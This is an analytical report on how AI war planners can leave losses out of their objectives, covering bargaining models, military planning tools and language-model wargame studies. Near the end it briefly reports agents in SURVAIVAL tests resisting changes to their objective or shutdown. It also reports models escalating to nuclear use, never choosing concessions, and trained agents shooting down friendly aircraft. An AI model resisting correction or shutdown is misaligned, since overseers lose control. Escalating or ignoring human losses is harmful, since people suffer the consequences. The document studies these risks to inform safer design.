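| 0.5 | 0.5 | exactly 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | none | exactly 0.5 |

If only A's planner ignores losses, the only remaining deal gives A 60%. B's planner still counts B's losses, so it would accept 40% to avoid a war. If both planners ignore losses, each requires 60%, so no deal is possible.

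A's planner can give A bad advice even when its loss weight is well above zero. If the two sides currently split the stake evenly, A already has 0.5. A surprise attack is worth only 0.4 to A, but a planner with a loss weight below 0.5 values it at more than 0.5 and recommends it.

If there is no first-strike advantage, two planners that ignore losses entirely can still accept an even split, because war looks to them like a coin toss for the whole stake, which is worth exactly as much as half of it. Ignoring losses therefore doesn't cause a war by itself, but it removes the margin for error in the planners' estimates of their own chances of winning. When both planners count losses in full, those estimates can total up to 140% before a deal becomes impossible. When neither does, a deal is impossible if the total exceeds 100%, for example if A thinks it would win 51% of the time and B correctly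 puts its own chance at 50%.

Ignoring losses also weakens deterrence, because A's planner multiplies the damage from any threatened retaliation by w. If w is zero, even a threat of nuclear retaliation has no effect, although B can still deter an attack by improving its defences. A small loss weight may be enough for deterrence if the threatened damage is very large. If retaliation would inflict losses on A of ten times the stake, a planner that counted only 2% of them would subtract 0.2 from the value of attacking. A planner that counts all its losses subtracts the same amount in the running example.

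A planner with a loss weight of zero will still protect tanks that it needs for the next battle, because losing them would reduce its chance of winning. Officers who saw only how it handled tanks could easily conclude that it cared about losses. But if two plans are equally likely to win and one destroys twice as many of its own side's cities, it has no reason to choose the less destructive one.

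### Leaders who gain more than they risk

Human decision makers can have distorted objectives too. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War* (2007), modelled a leader whose share of the gains from war differs from their share of what the country puts at risk. They call the first share divided by the second political bias, written here as b. A ruler who controls 10% of the country's wealth but would keep 30% of the spoils has a bias of 3. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1. Bias can also be below 1, for instance if a leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

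In the model, war destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth whoever wins, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. If the leader's country wins with probability p and nobody can pay to prevent the war, the leader wants to fight when

b × p × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × (own wealth).

The left-hand side is the expected gain, scaled by the leader's bias, and the right-hand side is the expected loss.

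Suppose two countries each have a wealth of 100 and even odds of winning. War destroys 10% of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. Each country then expects to gain 20 and lose 30, so a leader wants war only if their bias is above 1.5. Two unbiased leaders never both want war, but one of them might. For example, if the odds are even regardless of wealth, a poor country has little to lose and much to gain from attacking a rich one.

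Countries can often avoid such a war if one pays the other and the recipient can be held to its promise. In the example, an unbiased leader expects a net loss of 10 for the country from war and will pay up to 10 to prevent it. A rival leader with a bias of 2 will accept 5. At a bias of 3, the rival demands 10, which is the most the unbiased leader will pay, so any higher bias leads to war.

More generally, let leader 1 want war and leader 2 want peace. If p is country 1's chance of winning and W₁ and W₂ are the two countries' wealth, a payment can prevent the war when

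C / G ≥ (1 − p)(b₁b₂ − 1) / (1 + b₁W₂ / W₁).

If both leaders are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero, so some payment always works. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this could explain why democracies rarely fight each other, provided their leaders tend to be less biased than dictators. But a fairly small bias in the peaceful country can also cause a war. If leader 1 has a bias of 3 and leader 2 has a bias of 1.2, leader 2 doesn't want to fight and will pay 6 to avoid it, but leader 1 demands 10.

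A payment may also strengthen the country that receives it, and if nobody can enforce the agreement, that country may attack anyway. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, the threatened country would pay up to 10 for peace, but paying 10 would raise the aggressor's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and the aggressor would still attack. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and keeps the peace.

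Political bias differs slightly from a low loss weight. A biased leader discounts everything the country could lose, including territory or wealth that the enemy would take after a victory. A planner with a loss weight of zero ignores the destruction but still counts what the enemy would take. In the example with two countries of equal wealth, this planner would rate war and peace equally because war offers an even chance of gaining or losing 40, whereas a leader with a bias of 3 would be eager to fight. A planner that copied such a leader's priorities would therefore be more dangerous than one that ignored casualties.

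### Choosing a hawk on purpose

A country might want a biased leader, because rivals will pay more to avoid a war with one. Here are the results in the same example when the citizens of A and B choose between a leader with a bias of 1 and a leader with a bias of 3.

| Leaders' biases | Result | Effect on A's citizens | Effect on B's citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Peace without a payment | 0 | 0 |
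| A's is 3, B's is 1 | B pays A 10 | +10 | −10 |
| Both 3 | War | −10 on average | −10 on average |

Jackson and Morelli find that at least one country will choose a biased leader. If the countries know exactly what a war would involve, they can still avoid it by choosing leaders who demand no more than the other side will accept. If they don't, they may choose a leader whose demands turn out to be too high, and end up at war. For example, if it turns out that the winner would take 60% of the loser's wealth instead of 40%, a leader with a bias of 3 now demands about 17, the unbiased rival still pays at most 10, and they fight. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time and finds the stronger result that a country will always select a leader biased towards war if it can.

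A government could give its AI war planner a low loss weight for the same reason. In the running example, A would get at least 60% of the stake if its planner ignored losses and B's counted them in full. If B's planner ignored losses too, there would be no deal that both sides preferred to war. The strategy also works only if B knows what A's planner is optimising. B can study a leader's speeches and past decisions, but A could show B one version of its software and run another. If B doesn't believe that A's planner ignores losses, B will offer too little, and A will go to war instead of getting the concession.

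### What rulers and voters have at stake

Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that rulers start wars more readily when other people suffer the losses. He thought citizens would be very cautious about a war that needed their consent, since they would have to fight in it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets, hunts or country houses, so he may go to war "as on a pleasure party for the most trivial reasons". Kant also wanted to stop states from borrowing to fund conflicts with each other, because easy credit made wars easy to start.

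*No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) tests whether personal risk affects how legislators vote. It compares members of the US Congress who had draft-age sons with those who had draft-age daughters, using votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974. Members supported conscription 58% of the time on average, and those with sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for it.

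These politicians were 12.7 points more likely to vote for conscription one year after their youngest son passed the age limit than one year before. This is strong evidence of self-interest, because if having a son at risk had simply taught them more about what war does to families, they should have kept their new views after he became too old to serve. The result is weaker evidence that personal risk keeps countries out of wars, since members with draft-age sons were no less likely to side with foreign policy hawks on votes unrelated to the draft.

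Personal risk can also make leaders more warlike. Chiozza and Goemans argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* that leaders who expect to leave office through an election have much to lose from a conflict, while those who fear a coup or revolution have little to lose and may gain from one. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans find that leaders are more willing to make concessions when the result of a dispute has less effect on their hold on power and losing office would be less dangerous for them. According to Caltech, Gibilisco and Crisman-Cox found that the prospect of voters punishing them for backing down can make democratic leaders avoid a crisis, or start one in the hope that the opponent will give in.

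Kant's argument therefore holds only if war endangers the ruler more than a concession would. A king who would lose his throne for giving up a province has plenty at stake, but that risk gives him a reason to fight.

### Is an AI planner like Kant's ruler?

An AI war planner has even less to lose than Kant's ruler, who could be overthrown or captured, but it also gets none of the spoils. Jackson and Morelli define political bias as a leader's share of the gains from war divided by their share of the losses. For the planner, this would be zero divided by zero, so the definition can't be used to predict how it will behave. Its advice depends on its objective, which can count every loss in full even though the planner suffers none.

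Designers can give soldiers' deaths as much weight as they like in an AI planner's objective. This is an advantage over human rulers, because no constitution can make a king feel each soldier's death as the soldier's family does. The weight also doesn't have to change with anyone's private circumstances, as it seems to have done for members of Congress whose sons grew too old for the draft.

A planner whose objective leaves out its own side's losses, whether by choice or because the reward function is incomplete, may have no other reason to avoid them. A king who risks nothing himself may still pity his soldiers or worry that their families will revolt. Training might give a planner something like pity, but its designers would have to check that this affected its recommendations. Even a planner that counts losses properly can't restrain a leader who doesn't want to listen, and a leader with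 a bias of 3 would have an obvious motive to ask for a planner with different priorities.

### What officers did when no crew was at risk

Drones provide a partial test of what happens when decision makers stop worrying about deaths on their own side. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make governments more willing to use force because it seems less risky. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has studied this effect and what happens after an enemy shoots a drone down.

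In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked 78 military officers whether they would recommend attacking a rival state's chemical weapons plant. All of them read that the mission had a moderate chance of success and that the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the US force, and only the type of force varied. A separate survey asked 1,609 members of the American public whether they approved of a similar mission, and also varied its chance of success.

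| Force sent | Officers who would launch the mission | Public approval if success was unlikely | Public approval if success was likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed bomber | 31% | 20% | 61% |
| Drone | 63% | 40% | 77% |

Officers were about eight times as likely to recommend sending a drone as sending ground troops, although each group had fewer than 30 people, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The public also preferred drones, but more people approved of sending troops on a mission that would probably work than of sending a drone on one that probably wouldn't. When 303 people in a smaller survey were asked whether the United States should launch the mission, the type of force made no significant difference to their answers.

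Lin-Greenberg also ran wargames with 28 people who had military experience. When the seven teams had to choose an aircraft for a risky reconnaissance flight, six sent only a drone. The seventh sent a drone and a crewed aircraft together, because it thought the enemy would be less likely to shoot at people. The teams clearly preferred drones, but they had to send something, so the result doesn't show that having drones led to more flights.

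The results for retaliation were the opposite. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes how a fictional state then shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams had lost a drone, and the other three had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board.

None of the teams that had lost a drone recommended air strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for future flights and shows of force, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator" (a type of drone). All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and two also sent troops across the border to recover the bodies. Some members of these teams were angry, but the teams mostly discussed deterring further attacks and not looking weak.

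Seven teams are too few for statistical tests. But in a survey of 158 officers, Lin-Greenberg again found milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Some real incidents fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

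States also seem readier to shoot at drones. In another of Lin-Greenberg's surveys, 51% of officers would have shot down an armed drone approaching a coalition base, but only 10% would have shot down an armed crewed aircraft. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025) reports that NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones in their airspace, but intercepted three Russian fighter jets that entered Estonia's airspace without shooting them down.

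Whether drones lead to more or less escalation overall depends on how many missions a state flies, how many aircraft it loses, and how often it retaliates for a loss. Suppose a state would fly ten crewed missions in a crisis, lose 10% of the aircraft, and retaliate for half of those losses. It would launch an average of 0.5 retaliatory strikes. With drones, it might fly 30 missions and lose 30% of the aircraft, but retaliate for only 5% of the losses, for an average of 0.45 strikes. These invented figures show how a state could use force much more often while escalation stayed about the same. Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes in *The Remote Revolution* that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar operations with crewed aircraft. He also warns that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response once the losses began to damage a state's ability to operate.

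A planner that ignores losses can't be expected to show the same restraint. A drone spares the crew, whereas this planner would send the crew and leave their deaths out of its calculations. When deciding whether to launch a mission, it would treat a crewed aircraft much as Lin-Greenberg's officers treated a drone. It might also assign little value to avenging the crew, but its government and the public would still know that people had died. With the invented figures, 30 crewed missions would lead to three lost aircraft and 1.5 retaliatory strikes, three times as many as before the planner began recommending extra flights.

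## How costs drop out of the objectives of planning systems

In Jackson and Morelli's model, biased leaders start wars because they bear too little of the losses. An AI war planner can give equally bad advice, without anyone intending it, if its designers leave some of the losses out of its objective. Outsiders can't easily check today's planning tools for this fault, because armed forces and their suppliers publish much more about what the tools produce than about how the tools score plans.

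### Planning tools in late 2026

The Maven Smart System, from the US software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors and helps commanders choose targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September. It also helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data systems. An omission in Maven could therefore affect far more decisions than an omission in any one of those systems.

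The Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand access to Maven. But sources told DefenseScoop that the department had disclosed very little about its progress in moving beyond scattered deployments (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). Other countries are also buying the software, including Poland, which signed a contract in November to use it in military decision-making, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) puts the price at about $300 million for five years and says the system will generate "possible action options".

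Thunderforge is closer to a full campaign planner. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) describes the US military's request for software that drafts operations plans, wargames them automatically, and compares their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Scale AI won the prototype contract in March 2025. US Indo-Pacific Command then prepared to use Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were both using it by October 2026.

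US Special Operations Command is testing another planner, Omega, under an agreement worth up to $7.5 million. *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (Vincent, 2026) describes how Omega links a commander's objectives, tactics and tasks in one plan and can repair the plan in seconds. Omega uses both classical planning algorithms and deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Its models are small enough to run at a headquarters that has lost its network connection.

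These descriptions reveal little about objectives. Thunderforge is supposed to compare risks, so it presumably counts some losses, but the announcement doesn't give their weights. Omega's maker has explained its methods without disclosing the reward. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises speed. *Media Monitor* cites independent tests in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36% sooner than control groups, with work at least as good. A plan can be produced quickly and written well but still leave out important losses. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy that knew the scoring rule could predict which plans the software would favour.

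### How a loss goes missing

Suppose a planner compares two plans, with gains and losses on the same scale. Plan A gains 60 and loses 5. Plan B gains 70 and loses 40. With a loss weight of w, they score

Plan A: 60 − 5w

Plan B: 70 − 40w.

A planner that ignores losses prefers plan B by 70 to 60, but one that counts them in full prefers plan A by 55 to 30. The scores are equal when the weight on losses, w, is 10/35, so the planner prefers plan A at any weight above about 0.29.

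This calculation weights every loss equally, but a real planner is more likely to count some losses in full and others not at all.

| How the loss disappears | Example | Would a larger penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation does not contain it | A battle map without civilians | No, because the simulated loss is always zero |
| It has zero weight | The simulator records friendly fire but the reward ignores it | Yes |
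| It falls after the planning horizon | Missiles fired this month are missing in six months | Only if the planner also looks further ahead |
| A poor proxy stands in for it | Vehicles lost stand in for soldiers killed | Only as far as the proxy tracks the real loss |
| It belongs to someone else | Damage to an ally's cities | Only if the objective includes the ally |

Suppose plan B's 40 points of losses are 12 for soldiers, 10 for civilians in an allied country, and 18 for trade lost over the following years, while plan A's losses are all for soldiers.

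| What the planner leaves out | Plan A's score | Plan B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 30 |
| Allied civilians | 55 | 40 |
| Lost trade | 55 | 48 |
| Allied civilians and lost trade | 55 | 58 |

Neither omission changes the planner's choice by itself, but together they do. In the last row, the planner counts 30% of plan B's losses. If it counted 30% of every loss, it would still choose plan A, by 58.5 to 58. Gaps in the objective can therefore do more harm than a uniformly low loss weight, because they lead the planner to favour plans whose losses the objective omits.

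Designers sometimes deliberately leave a harm out of the objective. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a penalty for damaging friendly aircraft. The agents fought better without it, so the researchers left it out, even though their results included cases of agents shooting down aircraft on their own side.

The Pentagon recognises that the planning horizon is a problem. In Harper's report, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, says the department has underestimated how long wars would last and is not yet good at using supply data to prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. If plan B lost 4 points in the first month and another point in each of the next 36 months, a planner would prefer plan A only if it looked more than a year ahead.

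Proxies can distort gains as well as losses. Destroyed targets are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether the enemy is any closer to accepting a settlement. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decisions, warns that optimising only for enemy casualties or captured territory could repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition.

Even when w is 1, the objective can omit other people's losses, because w covers only the planner's own side. A government may still want to protect foreign civilians for moral, legal or political reasons. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models targeted civilian objects, with violation rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. These models are now old, and the rates don't show whether the models gave civilian harm too little weight or failed to recognise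 the targets as civilian, faults that would need different remedies.

More careful design would not fill every gap in an objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's reward function to a contract. People who draft contracts can't describe everything they want in every situation, and neither can designers who turn a goal into a reward.

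### Why better optimisation can make an omission worse

A planner with an incomplete objective may still be useful, so we need to know when it starts to do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model in which people value L different things, called attributes. A designer gives a machine an objective that covers only J of them, where J is less than L. The machine then changes the world step by step to score as highly as possible on that objective. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can't increase one attribute without reducing another.

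Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve its score.

Suppose a country has 100 units of electricity to divide between its army and civilians, and the value of each share is the square root of its units. The army starts with 10 units and civilians with 90, so the total value is √10 + √90, or about 12.6. A planner whose objective includes only the army's supply will keep moving electricity to the army.

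| Army's units | Civilians' units | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

Officers who checked halfway through would correctly conclude that the planner was working well. The harm comes later, after the army has most of what it needs.

In this example the damage stops at 10, because civilians' electricity supply can't fall below zero. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no such limit. Suppose that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states of the world with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Then optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level or lower, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if one of these sets is not compact, some incomplete objective avoids this result.

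Loosely, compactness means that a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each extra unit of something people already have plenty of is worth less than what they gave up for it.

The theorem describes what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely with a fixed objective. A tool that drafts only three plans may stop while optimisation is still helpful. The model also assumes that no attribute helps to produce another. This assumption fits many civilian losses better than military ones, since surviving tanks help to win the next battle.

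Even so, the theorem is a reason to worry more about losses left out of the objective as planners improve. A staff officer comparing three plans may never see one that gains 71 and loses 400. A search through a million plans is much more likely to find it, and a planner that ignores losses would rank it above both plan A and plan B.

### What published wargame agents count

The best-documented example is *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a system that writes candidate military plans, called courses of action. It used GPT-4 Turbo to plan a river crossing in a military version of the video game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units faced 17 enemy units. The score added 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost and each unit that retreated over a bridge it had crossed.

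Under these rules, a force that crosses and destroys every enemy unit scores 330 if it loses nothing and 170 if it loses everything. A force that stays where it is scores 0. Pulling a unit back across a bridge subtracts 10 points, the same as losing the unit, so there is little reason to save soldiers by retreating. The score counts a scout the same as a tank and has no term for civilians or the economy.

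After human feedback, the best version of COA-GPT scored only 3.4% less than a human expert, but its plans lost more friendly units than those of the expert or the earlier AI agents. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle. That seems plausible, but the language model also never trained on the score. Its prompt asked, without giving any numbers, for plans that balanced cost and risk against the advantage gained, so the extra casualties are not good evidence of how heavily it weighted losses.

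The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that COA-GPT was still experimental in July 2026, when soldiers used it in a large Army exercise. Researchers can now swap its components without rebuilding the system, so the current version may not use the 2024 scoring rule.

Newer research systems also tend to count their own side's losses, usually by comparing them with the enemy's. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) trained agents in Atlatl, a simple wargame from the US Naval Postgraduate School. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent for the online strategy game Generals.io, and *TABX* (2026) is a battle simulator for training teams of agents. Generals.io and TABX are not military planning tools, but their designers faced the same choices about what to reward.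 *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a framework for generating and evaluating small-unit plans, does not prescribe specific rewards, describing them as "defined arbitrarily" but likely to depend on terrain, enemy destruction and friendly losses.

| System | How it counts losses on its own side | What this can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT's 2024 test | −10 per unit, against +10 per enemy unit | Civilians, the economy and differences between units |
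| Atlatl agents | Subtracts the enemy's points for combat and cities from its own | Harm to the people in the cities |
| Generals.io agent | Extra reward for a higher ratio of its land, army and castles to the enemy's | Losses that shrink both sides in proportion |
| TABX | Gives both sides' average health equal weight | Any benefit from avoiding a fight |

Subtracting the enemy's result from one's own makes sense in a game with one winner, but it removes the main reason for restraint in the bargaining model. In the running example, a surprise attack gives state A 0.4 and state B 0.2, while an even split gives each 0.5. A planner that scores only A's result waits, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A planner that scores A's result minus B's attacks, because an attack puts A ahead by 0.2 and an even split leaves the two level.

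This planner counts A's losses in full, but B's equal losses cancel them out. If B's planner uses the same kind of score, each side wants 60% of the stake and no deal is possible, just as if both planners had a loss weight of zero. A reviewer who only checked that the objective had a term for friendly casualties would miss the problem.

TABX penalises restraint more directly. An agent earns 1 point for a win, loses 1 for a defeat, and also scores the change in its side's health relative to the enemy's. If time runs out with both sides equally healthy, its team loses. Suppose health counts on the same scale as winning. The agent's team then scores −1 if neither team attacks. A battle at even odds that leaves the winner with 10% of its health is worth 1.1 to the winner and −1.1 to the loser, or 0 on average. An agent trained on this rule would therefore risk near-total destruction to avoid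 a standoff.

The designers of TABX had a good reason for the rule, because the penalty for defeat had often made agents avoid combat and so learn little about fighting. A military planning system trained under this rule could be useful once a battle had begun, but officers should not use it to decide whether to start one.

### Putting the losses back

The simplest remedy is to subtract the planner's own losses from its objective without offsetting them against the enemy's. Designers may resist this if it makes their agents less effective in combat, as the friendly-fire penalty did. But counting losses doesn't always weaken an agent. The Generals.io agent attacked too readily when its reward depended only on the result of the game. After its designers added rewards for land, army and castles, it took fewer unnecessary risks and won 71.9% of games against an agent without those rewards. However,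 it had learned to protect what it needed to win, and that would not help civilians who contributed nothing to victory.

Casualty limits don't require designers to decide how much territory a life is worth. A limit of 30 points would rule out plan B, which loses 40. A limit of 45 would allow both plans, and a planner that ignored losses below the limit would choose plan B. Limits on average losses can also allow plans with a small chance of disaster. A plan with a one in ten chance of losing 200, and no losses otherwise, has an average loss of 20, so it would pass a limit of 30. A planner should therefore limit the worst plausible loss and also include a penalty in its objective for losses below that limit. Neither measure can account for losses that the planner's simulation leaves out.

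Penalties for side effects are meant to protect things the designers forgot to list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine's objective correctly values the attributes it includes, and the machine leaves all others unchanged, any improvement in its score is a real improvement. They accept that leaving the others unchanged would be difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown. War makes this harder because an attack affects almost everything in its path. A strict penalty would make the planner very cautious about attacking in peacetime, but it could also make the planner reject a necessary defence during an invasion.

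Armstrong and Levinstein propose measuring an AI's impact against what would have happened if the AI had never existed. A war planner using this measure would have to predict what the enemy would have done in the planner's absence. If the planner overestimated the enemy's aggression, it could treat the damage from its own attack as damage that would have happened anyway.

People can also keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that at each review the designer include the attributes where a small change currently matters most, relative to the resources it uses. They prove that this improves outcomes as long as the machine makes only small changes between reviews and doesn't waste resources. If the machine can destroy things for almost no benefit, the only way to guarantee that it does no harm is to switch it off immediately.

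War makes both conditions harder to meet. At the rate of 13,000 targets in 38 days, US forces would strike about 2,400 between weekly reviews, and fighting destroys resources on both sides. Reviewers also need to be able to change the objective or shut the planner down, and some agents in the SURVAIVAL tests resisted similar decisions.

Having a person approve each plan is not enough, because that person usually sees only the scores. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect AI decision-support systems to contribute directly to decisions about going to war. They warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow a computer's recommendations. An officer who sees plan B ahead by 58 to 55 cannot tell that the planner left out 28 points of plan B's losses.

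People should therefore review the objective before a crisis, with finance officials, lawyers and allies who know about losses that a military staff might overlook. The planner could also show how easily its recommendation would change. In this case, it could report that another 3 points of losses would bring plan B level with plan A. An officer might then ask whether the calculation included trade.

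A planner built on a language model is harder to review because it may have no explicit scoring rule. Reviewers would have to infer its loss weight from its choices, for example by raising plan B's losses until the model switched to plan A. If it switched when they reached 15, its loss weight would be about 1, and if it switched only at 55, about 0.2. They would need to repeat the test with different scenarios and wording, since the model may give soldiers' lives less weight in one briefing than in another.

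## How language models behave when stakes, deadlines and goals change

Researchers have run such tests, mostly in simulated crises. They put a language model in charge of a country, change the stakes, the time limit or the goal, and see how far the model escalates. Several of these changes resemble the conditions that close the bargaining range, but most of the experiments changed more than one thing at a time.

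### The first wargames

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five language models play wargames among eight invented nations. Each game began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Over 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five models escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. They sometimes cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first as reasons for their actions.

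In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to the framing of the scenario, and took little account of differences between opponents. The models in both studies are now well out of date, but the studies gave language models a reputation for escalating that later researchers have tried to explain.

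### Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known recent experiment is in *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see. Complete surrender scored −95, pulling all forces back to where they began scored 0, and all-out conventional war scored 100. A first strike with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon scored 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres scored 1,000.

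Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games and 900 (between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning) in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with deadlines. In one of its defeats with a deadline, Claude was close to total victory and had interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve.

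Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7% of choices.

Accounts of the experiment differ over what happened in 95% of the games. Payne uses that figure both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use. The rates for individual models fit both statements, since they imply that each occurred in 20 of the 21 games. The one game without tactical nuclear use was GPT-5.2's match against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

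All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. There were three, and two came from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, including signalling, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 chose actions worth 950 and 725 in two games, and the rule raised both to 1,000, an all-out attack. Gemini ordered the third attack deliberately.

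Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, but none did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. A planner that mistakes accidents for deliberate escalation will set its suspicion, q, too high.

Nuclear threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that reached tactical use. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, applies the 25% figure to tactical use, which makes nuclear strikes look slightly more effective than they were.

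### Was it the deadline?

Payne acknowledges that the experiment could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did.

| Scenario | Deadline | What Payne told the models | GPT-5.2's highest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | Allies will defect if you look weak | 125 to 250 |
| Power transition | None | One state is rising and the other is declining | 175 to 450 |
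| Resource race | 15 turns | Whoever holds more territory takes everything | 450 to 725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | Losing this territory could lead to further losses | 850 to 950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat means the end of your government | 725 to 1,000 |
| First-strike fear | 15 turns | The enemy is about to attack, and hesitating means annihilation | 950 to 1,000 |

Three of the four scenarios with deadlines also put a condition for war into the prompt: a winner-take-all prize, an existential stake or a large first-strike advantage. GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to these as much as to the deadline. The standoff is better evidence of the deadline's effect, because it threatened neither side with destruction and GPT-5.2 still reached at least 850. But Payne told one side in that scenario that it was weaker in conventional forces and had to rely on nuclear deterrence, and GPT-5.2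 played it only twice.

The paper's appendix mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. GPT-5.2 de-escalated in those rounds, even though Payne had told it that survival depended on acting first. They are the closest thing to a direct comparison, but they are not among the 21 games, and Payne gives no figures for them.

Chupilkin tested the effect of a known ending more cleanly, by changing one feature of a simple game at a time. In each period, two models chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. War broke out in 65% of 80 games when the models did not know how many periods there would be, and in all 80 when Chupilkin told them there would be exactly ten. The known ending had a larger effect than adding a third player, which raised the war rate to 81%, or letting the models exchange messages, which lowered it to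 43%.

The models were following the incentives of Chupilkin's game, in which attacking while the other side did nothing gave a better result than anything else, including mutual peace. Attacking is therefore advantageous in the tenth and last period, because the other side can't retaliate afterward. A player who expects an attack in the tenth period has no reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. These incentives resemble the running example with a first-strike advantage of 0.5, where a surprise attack beats an even split, so the experiment shows how models behave when the argument for restraint has already failed.

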